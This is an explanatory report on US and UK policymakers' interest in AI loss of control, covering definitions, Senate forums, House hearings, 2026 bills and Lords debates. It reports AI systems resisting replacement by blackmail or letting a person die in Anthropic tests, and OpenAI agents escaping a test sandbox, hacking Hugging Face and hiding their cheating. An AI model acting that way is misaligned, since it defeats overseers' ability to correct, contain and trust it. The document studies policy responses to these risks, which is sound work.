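# US and UK policymakers' interest in AI loss-of-control scenarios, and how it has been measured

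## What would count as a policymaker's interest in loss of control?

"Loss of control" means that artificial intelligence (AI) systems operate outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Alan Turing and other founders of computing raised the possibility. Legislators and officials in the United States and the United Kingdom took it up much later, and observers disagree about how seriously they take it. One early sign of interest is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, a single sentence that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center lists among the signatories Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, and Lord Fairfax and Lord Strathcarron, both of the House of Lords. Reports that Lieu was the only sitting legislator to sign can therefore be right only about Congress.

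What such a signature shows about a politician depends on what they think "control" means and how much they would do about losing it.

### The terms

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science for governments, defines loss of control narrowly, as cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For example, a company might lose control suddenly after letting an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, manage its cloud computing. The agent might copy itself onto servers that the company does not own, disable the monitoring software and keep running when the engineers try to shut it down. Researchers have seen parts of this behaviour in the laboratory, but Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems could not yet combine them.

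In a gradual case, one firm after another hands pricing, hiring and investment to AI because its competitors have done so, and no AI system escapes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes such an economy, which looks healthy by the usual measures. Output grows, and people may live well on dividends or public payments, but labour's share of income drifts towards zero and AI systems make more and more of the decisions. If a government later wanted people to make those decisions again, there might be nobody left who could.

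The House of Lords Library, which briefs peers before debates, calls the two kinds "active" and "passive" loss of control. Researchers weigh them differently. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the active kind, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios, which it says all assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The distinction matters when studying politicians, because a questionnaire that mentions only rogue machines would miss a member who worries about losing control through a slow handover.

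Misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims other than those its developers or users intended, is one possible cause of loss of control. It doesn't always lead to that. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, but nobody lost control of anything. People could also lose control without misalignment, because someone had built a system to resist interference or because of what Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) call a "pure malfunction" in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*.

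Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, or across all or almost all of them under some definitions. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across most domains. Neither term implies that anyone has lost control, but a speaker can easily conflate the ideas. At a House hearing on 25 June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a clip from *The Matrix* and described its rogue machine army, "broken loose from human control", as a form of AGI (U.S. Congress, 2025). He then warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI and that Americans would face surveillance and suppression. Someone counting speeches would probably classify this one as being about rogue AI, even though much of the fear in it is of AI that obeys the Chinese government.

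Bills can also be unclear about what loss of control means. Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, reports and expert statements and found no agreed one. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines loss of control to include a system that behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that covers a customer-service chatbot that grants a refund against company policy. Stix and colleagues would class such an event as a "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily. They reserve "bounded" loss of control for events that do great damage and are hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control for permanent catastrophe such as human extinction. We cannot tell from a senator's support for the bill which of these they have in mind.

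### What most political talk about AI concerns

Many of politicians' worries about AI have little to do with loss of control. In misuse, a person uses a system to cause harm, and the system does what that person wants. Deepfakes, which are AI-generated recordings or images of people saying or doing things they never did, are mostly misuse. Job losses can come from AI that works exactly as its makers intended. These concerns can still overlap with loss of control, since a malicious person could build a system designed to escape control, and a gradual handover of the economy to AI would probably begin with job losses.

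Several studies give a rough idea of how policymakers divide their attention among AI risks. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined debate about AI and work in 33 parliaments and found that lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1 percent of the content about threats. Because the study covers only debate about work, it does not measure how much of parliamentary speech overall concerns loss of control. *Regulating AI* (2026), which compared reports from AI committees in US states with research on human–computer interaction, comes closer. It found that the committees gave significantly less space to severe but unlikely scenarios than the researchers did. Misinformation appeared in 44 percent of the committee reports, close to its share in the research. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, including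 one on journalism and one on election deepfakes.

Sorting policymakers' concerns by topic takes judgement. Newsday reported that members at a House roundtable in April 2026 brought up sensitive government data in chatbots, pornographic deepfakes and AI's energy use. Representative John McGuire worried that an AI system might stop US forces from taking lethal action because it had reached its own moral conclusion. That is a worry about control, but a researcher sorting by topic would likely put it under defence.

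Counts from 2023 or 2024 may understate current attention to loss of control. In September 2026, Alex LaCasse wrote for the privacy association IAPP that, after a run of high-profile cyber incidents, concern was growing in American politics that developers could lose control of frontier models (the most capable ones).

### Four levels of interest

"Interest" can mean at least four things. A hypothetical congresswoman, Ruth Calder, can illustrate them. She sits on a science committee and has a large data centre in her district.

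Attention means raising the subject. Calder shows attention when she asks a witness whether an AI system could escape its developers, even though an aide wrote the question that morning and she thinks the idea is far-fetched.

Belief means thinking that loss of control has a non-negligible chance of happening. A year later, after two long conversations with a researcher she trusts, Calder thinks there is perhaps a one in ten chance of a serious loss of control in her children's lifetime. She tells almost nobody and keeps working on hospital closures and flood insurance.

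Priority means ranking the subject above other concerns. If someone had asked Calder that year for her ten most pressing issues, she would have put AI control eighth. If an accident at an AI company had then frightened her, she would have moved AI control up to second.

Commitment means acting on a concern despite having something to lose. Calder still believes in the danger and still ranks it second, but she votes against a bill that would let a federal agency halt the training of dangerous systems. The leaders of her party and the owner of the data centre both oppose the bill.

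Policymakers don't have to reach these levels in order. A legislator may vote for a bill aimed at loss of control because he dislikes technology companies, without believing that an AI will escape anyone's control. Policymakers can also make loss of control a priority without thinking it likely. Experts disagree widely about its likelihood, as Bengio and colleagues report, and a legislator who puts it at one in a hundred may still rank it near the top because so much would be at stake.

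### What kind of evidence reveals which level

Speeches and questions are evidence of attention. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Representative Jill Tokuda, who asked a witness whether "a loss of control by any nation-state, including our own" could produce an independent AGI that the whole world would have to deal with. Tokuda mentioned loss of control explicitly, but in a question that built on testimony the witness had already given. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an informal review in which AI models searched for and scored the public statements of every member of Congress, placed her among those who take both AGI and its dangers seriously, but noted that very few statements supported this rating. The search found no substantial remarks on AI from 151 members, some of whom may be indifferent, while others may have views they have never had reason to express.

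Private briefings are better suited to revealing what legislators believe, because a legislator can admit to fear or ignorance when there is no audience. But outsiders usually learn what was said from the advocate who arranged the meeting. These accounts may overstate a legislator's interest, because advocates have a cause to promote and politicians are practised at pleasing visitors.

A signed statement is public evidence of what a policymaker believes, and sometimes of what they prioritize, but how much it shows depends on its wording. The 2023 statement explicitly calls for priority, and its signatures appear authentic, since staff checked them by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. But the statement doesn't mention loss of control, so someone who mainly feared that terrorists would use AI to design a pathogen could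 sincerely sign it. It also doesn't commit signers to supporting any law. Signing a call for legislation, such as the campaign statement that the advocacy group ControlAI asks UK parliamentarians to back, is a somewhat greater commitment.

Bills and votes come closest to showing commitment. On 23 July 2026, Congressman Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so where a system can cause catastrophic harm. Introducing a bill shows much more commitment than a signature does. But it carries less political risk than voting for one against party leaders or a large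 local employer, and most members never face that choice on a given subject because no bill reaches them. A reader of *What Washington Says About AGI* who had begun working in policy argued that a politician can voice concern about a problem and still vote against every bill that addresses it, using each bill's flaws as an excuse.

Surveys can in principle measure all four levels, including among people who have said nothing in public. They are particularly useful for measuring priority, because researchers can ask respondents to rank AI control against immigration or the cost of housing, which a speech never requires. They are weaker on commitment, because they record only what people say they would do.

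How far to trust a survey depends first on who answered it. In a representative sample, researchers choose or weight respondents so that their answers can stand for a whole population, such as all members of the House of Commons. A convenience sample consists of people the researchers could reach through their own contacts, so its answers may not hold for anyone else. For example, if an AI safety group sends a questionnaire to the aides on its mailing list, those who already care about the issue will tend to be the ones who reply.

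Policymakers may also misstate their concern because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that the questioner or the public would approve of. A legislator might exaggerate her concern to a campaigner but play it down to a pollster for fear of sounding like a science-fiction enthusiast. The Center for AI Safety said it kept its statement so short partly because such concerns are difficult to voice.

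### Whose views

The word "policymaker" covers people in very different positions. Backbenchers, the members of the UK Parliament who hold no government post or opposition front-bench role, can say more or less what they like about AI, and ordinary members of Congress have similar freedom. Their statements are a fair guide to their own opinions but a poor guide to what a government will do. British ministers speak for the government, often in words that officials drafted, so their answers may express more or less worry than they personally feel.

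Aides decide which briefings reach a legislator and write many of the questions the legislator asks. They may know or care far more about AI than the legislator does, but the legislator casts the vote. A survey that aides fill in measures the aides' opinions, even when the questions are about "your office". Serving officials advise ministers in private and seldom publish their personal views.

Former officials are the easiest group to hear from, and their views are the easiest to read too much into, including in surveys of national security practitioners. They can speak freely, they no longer have to weigh AI against the rest of a government's business, and those who do speak have chosen the subject. The signatories of the 2023 statement include Lieu, who had a vote in Congress, and three former officials who did not: Andy Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense; Allison Macfarlane,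 a former chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission; and Mark Beall, a former director of AI strategy and policy at the Department of Defense.

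## What have members of Congress said and done about loss of control?

Ted Lieu's signature in May 2023 put one of Congress's 535 voting members on record. Over the next three and a half years, more members raised the possibility of people losing control of AI, at first mostly at events where experts had brought it up. From July 2026, they were also reacting to AI agents that had broken out of tests. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law aimed at the problem.

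### The Senate's closed forums in 2023

In the autumn of 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, ran a series of closed "AI Insight Forums" with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Invited experts spoke to senators and their staff and submitted written statements. The December forum was titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios".

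Malo Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe. In his *Written statement*, Bourgon (2023) told the senators that if developers built such AI with anything like their current understanding, "a loss-of-control scenario will result". He reasoned that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so an engineer who looks inside one sees only trillions of numbers and can't tell why it behaves as it does. Such a system, he argued, could end up with aims that conflict with ours. If it were also better than people at science, persuasion and strategy, he thought human extinction was the most likely outcome. He did not think the systems of 2023 posed that threat. He asked for a federal office with the power to license frontier development, a registry of advanced chips, and an international coalition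 whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe.

Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, disagreed with Bourgon, who wanted governments to prevent AGI. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, she compared fears of "God-like AI" with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She argued that halting physics research because of that fear would have been a mistake. But experts disagreed about AGI and policymakers couldn't know which of them were right, so she proposed an institute, modelled on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, that would devise tests for AGI, watch for its arrival and prepare a response.

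We know what these witnesses told the senators, but the forums were closed, so we know much less about what the senators thought. Holding a session on doomsday scenarios shows that senators, including the Senate's leader, were paying attention to them, but not that any of the four organisers believed Bourgon.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI training, spoke at the second forum, in October. He told the Washington Examiner, in *Organizer of AI ‘pause’ letter warns Congress is not moving fast enough*, that he tried to bring up superintelligence but a fellow speaker recommended leaving it out. This is weak evidence about senators' views, because it shows what one expert thought suitable for the event, and the senators held a forum on the subject within two months.

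### A hearing about China, June 2025

The fullest record of members discussing loss of control comes from a hearing on why the United States must lead in AI, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, which the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held on 25 June 2025. The transcript lists sixteen members as present, and fourteen of them spoke. Four raised the possibility that AI might itself turn on people or escape their control: the Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Jill Tokuda and the Republicans Neal Dunn and Nathaniel Moran. A generous count would add a fifth, the Republican Dusty Johnson.

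The witnesses had already raised the subject. Mark Beall, the former Pentagon official who signed the 2023 statement, told the committee the country was in two races. He described one as a commercial and military contest with China and the other, towards superintelligence, as "humanity against time". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described a test in which his staff had the company's model, Claude, act as an assistant at a fictional company. They gave it emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge of replacing it was having an affair. In some runs, Claude tried to blackmail the executive.

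Dunn had read about the test in Clark's newsletter. He said he was concerned that his computer could turn on him and use his banking data, and asked Clark whether he should worry. Clark said no, because American companies do this research and publish it, and he suggested that Congress make sure someone studied Chinese models for the same behaviour. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt "a lot better", then asked whether a Chinese system could behave one way for six months and differently afterwards.

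Krishnamoorthi, who had introduced the subject with a clip from *The Matrix*, later pressed Clark about another Anthropic experiment, in which an AI called Alex could save itself from replacement by letting a man called Kyle die. Clark confirmed that Alex had let Kyle die in the experiment. Krishnamoorthi also said that nobody should release AGI, whether American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.

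Moran said he understood that AI systems would soon conduct their own research and development, and solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control". But he asked how the United States could harness that ability while keeping it from China. When he asked which line the Chinese must not cross, Beall answered that the danger starts once a system can build its own successors, and Moran "absolutely" agreed.

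Tokuda's question about a loss of control by any state was the most direct. She also asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order". She had spent most of her five minutes on budget cuts at federal technology agencies and on who should pay for the power grid, so there was no time left for an answer, and she asked the witnesses to reply in writing.

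Johnson's remarks are hard to classify. He said what the committee had heard had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then asked about the risks of putting data centres abroad and whether too much emphasis on safety would slow the country down. The fear he expressed seems to have been mainly about losing to China.

A rough way to separate fear of AI from fear of China is to ask whether each member's concern would remain if China were not involved. Dunn would still worry that a computer might blackmail him. Krishnamoorthi would still want proof of safety before an American company released AGI, and Tokuda asked explicitly about the United States. Moran's concern depends much more on China, since he wanted the United States to have the capability he described as hard to control.

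A keyword search would have classified the speakers differently. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, talked about superintelligence at some length, but as a goal to pursue. He said the first country to reach it would probably become the superpower of the century, and he wanted the United States to pursue AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. The other eight speakers asked mainly about topics such as chip exports, state regulation, espionage, autonomous weapons and jobs.

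Four of fourteen speakers is a fairly high share for a hearing on another subject, but this committee is not representative of Congress. Its members chose or accepted work on national security, and they had just heard two witnesses describe AI systems resisting people. The four showed attention to loss of control. Dunn sounded as if he half believed in the danger. Krishnamoorthi's promise of a bill suggested commitment, although such a promise is easy to make at a hearing.

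### The House roundtable of April 2026

Ten months later, on 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with executives and academics on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Anthropic had just announced Mythos, a model it was limiting to selected customers because it appeared able to hack major institutions. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news story republished by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, gives the views of eight members.

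Their worries went well beyond the chatbots, deepfakes and weapons already mentioned. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects on their constituents. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to set sensible limits and imagined looking back in ten years with "the house" on fire. But Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was delighted by a panellist's automated factories, which reminded him of *Star Trek*, and asked how districts could attract AI firms.

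Only Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked about catastrophe directly. He asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of ITIF, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", and added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research. His position was similar to the one his colleague Omaar had given the Senate in 2023.

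Crane showed attention, though he did not say how the destruction might happen. A reporter chose which remarks from the roundtable to print, so the drop from four in fourteen in June 2025 to his one in eight does not show that interest fell.

### The breach at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to an assignment and tried to hide their cheating. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had also accessed other organisations' systems during tests, according to *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (MeriTalk, 2026).

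Several members of Congress wrote to OpenAI over the following weeks to ask for more information. A larger reaction came in the second week of September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported on 10 September that the response was broader than the response to earlier warnings from AI company staff, and that it included members who do not often engage forcefully with AI policy. Democrats led the calls for new rules, and a smaller number of Republicans joined them.

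Rozen describes the reactions of eight members. Among the Republicans, Senator Ted Cruz spoke on television about legislating against AI's "catastrophic risks", Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked the Speaker for a special session on AI, and Moran posted that Congress could not ignore the realities of AI. The Democrats included Patty Murray, who has great influence over federal spending, and Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly, both possible candidates for president in 2028. Kelly posted that Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously". The eight make up 1.5 percent of Congress. More may have reacted, since a news story wouldn't necessarily list everyone. But most of what these members said was too short and general to tell whether they feared loss of control, cyberattacks or an alarmed public.

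Besides posting, the other two questioned OpenAI. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to the company on 9 September to demand details of the breach, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked it about reports that its agents had used public websites to coordinate with one another. On 30 September Hawley chaired a subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI". *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reported that several senators backed a witness's call for companies to disclose more about such incidents, but that the hearing closed without agreement on what to do next.

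MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley told the hearing he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He wanted to make companies pay for the damage their agents cause, and he complained about executives who offer "talk about the end of the world, but don't blame us". Measured by activity, his interest would rank near the top of the Senate, yet he declined to say that he believed in the worst case. Because his stance set him against much of his party, it is a better sign of commitment than most.

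Meanwhile John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was privately negotiating a bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, an aide and a lobbyist told Reuters (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). It would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Thune said Congress could do this "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September the window to act before the November elections was "essentially shut". Roll Call cited a lack of consensus and President Trump's opposition to regulation as obstacles (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

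### What the bills say about loss of control

Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced their main bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a year earlier, on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, published by Biometric Update, explains that developers would have to submit any system above a computing-power threshold before putting it on the market. Those who refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

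In the text published by the U.S. Congress, the bill lists loss of control first among "adverse" AI incidents, followed by the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns AI into a weapon. Three months before the senators introduced the bill, Beall had urged the House committee to set up a testing programme for the same two risks, though the resemblance may be a coincidence. The bill also defines "scheming behavior", in which an AI system deceives the people who design or operate it. The rest of the list covers threats to critical infrastructure and the erosion of civil liberties, competition and healthy labour markets. A senator could therefore support the bill out of concern for jobs alone.

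On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders's office gave incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as reasons for the bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies that broke it.

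The bill defines superintelligence partly in terms of control. The definition covers systems that exceed human cognitive ability and systems that can plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists further criteria, including the ability to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. If any one of these criteria were enough, the ban might already cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The summary that MeriTalk quotes also includes AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which many people would call AGI.

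Sanders asked whether anyone really wanted a superintelligence that could act "independently of human control". He and Casar also said that their bill to ban superintelligence should be a top priority for Democrats if they won back Congress, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Members rarely say so plainly where loss of control ranks among their priorities. Casar also raised misuse, speaking of superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans or by rogue AI".

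Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 deals with whether people could regain control. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026. It would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", even if the developer was using the model only internally.

| Bill | Known sponsors and co-sponsors | Share of 535 members | Progress |
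|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | 2 at introduction | 0.4% | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025; no further action by June 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | 2 at introduction | 0.4% | Introduced in July 2026; Lieu plans to push for it in the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | At least 3, including Ro Khanna | 0.6% | Introduced in both chambers in September 2026 |
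| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte) | 12 | 2.2% | Introduced in June 2026; under revision in November |

These shares are low, but most members never co-sponsor most of the bills they would vote for, so the table is better evidence of who is leading on the issue than of how many would support it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill had not advanced by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*. In September, Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, presumably this one.

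In the same autumn of 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal also introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar children from using AI companion chatbots. It attracted four more co-sponsors, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 22 votes to 0 on 30 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Parents whose children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after long use of chatbots attended the vote. Senators probably put children's safety well above loss of control, but the committee each bill went to may also have mattered. The risk evaluation bill went to Commerce, whose chairman, Cruz, was working on his own catastrophic-risk legislation and may have had little reason to advance someone else's.

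### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two, so that figure would include voters angry about a data centre's effect on their electricity bills. In the same elections, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

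None of the four bills became law. They lapse when the congressional term ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Others have proposals too. Khanna reportedly plans a Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement (building better versions of themselves) until safeguards were in place. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, has proposed requiring developers to promptly report any loss of control over autonomous agents. Abdul El-Sayed, newly elected to the Senate from Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence. The Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, is revising it to add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, and may go ahead without him.

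Passing a law would still be difficult. Fifty-six senators are four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, and neither majority is close to the two-thirds needed to override a veto. On 4 December an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, reported no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. Congress also had not decided who would be in charge of AI. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction, and that Schumer, whom Democrats had just re-elected as their Senate leader, had not said whether he supported a joint committee.

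In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Moran as one of its three chairs. More than two dozen members joined, nearly 6 percent of the House. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions. The caucus suggests that attention lasted at least a couple of months after Coxon's resignation, although joining takes little effort and the name could also attract members who mainly want innovation.

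### Whether the statements cost anything

Tegmark told the Washington Examiner in 2023 that "it's not enough to talk the talk" and that Congress had to pass laws. His complaint still applied three years later. A sceptic could add that members talk most about the issue when doing so benefits them politically. The Los Angeles Times described potential presidential candidates rushing out AI proposals in September 2026 to show that they took the issue seriously. Axios suggested that even if Sanders's proposed ban did not pass, it showed that he believed there was an audience for much more aggressive policy.

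The timing supports part of this view. The burst of statements came within days of Coxon's resignation, and members could have made several of them a month earlier. But Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their risk evaluation bill ten months before the breach at Hugging Face, and Obernolte introduced his a month before it. Thune said in late July that he had been working on legislation "for quite a while". Reacting to events also doesn't make a politician insincere, since someone who thought an AI breakout was science fiction had good reason to reconsider after July 2026.

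Moran is probably the best counterexample to the sceptic's view. In June 2025 he told the China hearing that America could win the race if it would "get out of the way" of its innovators. By the end of 2026 he had become a chair of the new caucus and co-sponsored a bill to let the government order AI systems shut down, while a president from his own party was opposing new rules. That looks like a real change of priority, though he has not yet had to vote on any of it.

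## What has the UK Parliament said and done about loss of control?

The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, held two debates specifically about loss of control in January 2026, whereas members of the US Congress have often raised it at hearings on other subjects. A few MPs in the elected House of Commons have since proposed a power to shut down dangerous AI systems and a ban on superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI was involved in most of this.

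### The Lords debates of January 2026

Both debates were "questions for short debate", in which a peer puts a question to the government, other peers speak for a few minutes each, and a minister replies. There is no vote.

Lord Fairfax, the Conservative peer who signed the 2023 statement, opened the first debate on 8 January. He asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable, after the head of the security service MI5 warned of systems that might evade human control. Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, shows that twelve peers spoke besides the minister, and eight of them treated AI escaping human control as a serious danger. Fairfax wanted the government to say publicly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, to stop anyone developing it in the UK, and to champion an international ban. He thought there might be only five years to act. Baroness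 Cass, a crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party), feared there might be less.

Baroness Kidron, another crossbencher, would be a ninth if we count gradual loss of control. She argued that AI would evade human control because people had designed systems that nobody was responsible for and nobody could stop in time, not "because it suddenly becomes clever". Most of her speech was about Britain's dependence on American technology companies.

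Only Baroness Bennett, a Green, expressed doubt. She said there was a lot of hype about AGI, and that more and more experts thought the technology behind today's chatbots would never reach human-level intelligence without some kind of physical body. She spent most of her speech on power cuts, undersea cables and flood prediction. The other two speakers, Lord Colgrain and Baroness Browning, called for better regulation without saying whether they thought people could lose control of AI.

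Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the second debate on 29 January by asking whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Of the ten speakers Hansard lists besides the minister, eight took loss of control seriously by the same standard. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, told the House that "control is the key issue".

The peers disagreed much more about what to do. Five wanted a moratorium or a ban. Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would not regulate AI or help others do so. The other four opposed the idea or thought it would fail. Lord Tarassenko, who had discussed a moratorium with colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute, called it unenforceable. He wanted ministers to consider a law compelling companies to let the institute test their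 models.

Lord Markham, a Conservative, made the fullest case against a moratorium. He pointed out that building nuclear weapons takes enriched uranium and large facilities that other countries can see, and that North Korea acquired them anyway. Superintelligence would be much easier to hide, so he feared that if Western countries stopped, North Korea or al-Qaeda might build it first. But he also said that everyone in the debate understood the danger of AI pursuing aims different from ours, and he called a risk of around 10 percent "pretty significant". He wanted almost unlimited spending on checking whether models were aligned and on developing kill switches that Britain could offer to the world. Counting his opposition to a moratorium as disbelief in the risk would therefore misclassify him.

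Two peers, Baroness Foster and Lord Clement-Jones, spoke in both debates, so there were 20 different speakers. By this count, 14 of them thought loss of control was a serious risk, or 15 with Kidron. That is a large majority, but peers choose whether to speak, and those who find the subject silly have little reason to do so. The 20 are also a small part of a House with several hundred members.

Ministers also faced shorter questions. In Hansard for 26 January, Hunt asks about plans to regulate superintelligence, and in Hansard for 3 February, Baroness Berger asks when it will arrive and how it might affect the country.

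### A kill switch for data centres

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, raised loss of control in the Commons in spring 2026 by proposing a new clause, NC12, for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect essential services and their suppliers from cyberattack. The clause would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, during an AI emergency (UK Parliament, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

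The Secretary of State would first need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had suffered a security or operational failure, that an AI system had caused or contributed to it, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defines catastrophic risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. For example, the Secretary of State could switch off an AI system that was disabling hospital networks across the country. The clause covers misuse as well as loss of control, because it would apply whether the AI was acting on its own or on a hacker's instructions.

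Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order and hold regular emergency exercises. The Secretary of State would have to explain any order to Parliament within seven days. Ministers would also have to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including AI systems that could "escape human oversight".

The clause would probably work less well against the scenario that most worries its supporters, because the emergency has to involve an AI system that someone has made available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the UK. An experimental model that broke out during testing, as OpenAI's agents did that July, might not qualify. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said the clause would help if the government had reason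 to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain. The clause mentions superintelligence only in the list of subjects for the six-monthly reports, which refers to "systems described as" superintelligent, although ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* presents the clause as a possible first legal definition of the term.

Eleven MPs co-sponsored NC12: seven from Labour, two from the Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru and one independent. They included John McDonnell and Dawn Butler from Labour and George Freeman, a former Conservative science minister. Including Sobel, twelve of the 650 MPs (1.8 percent) sponsored it, close to the share of Congress that sponsored the FRONTIER Act.

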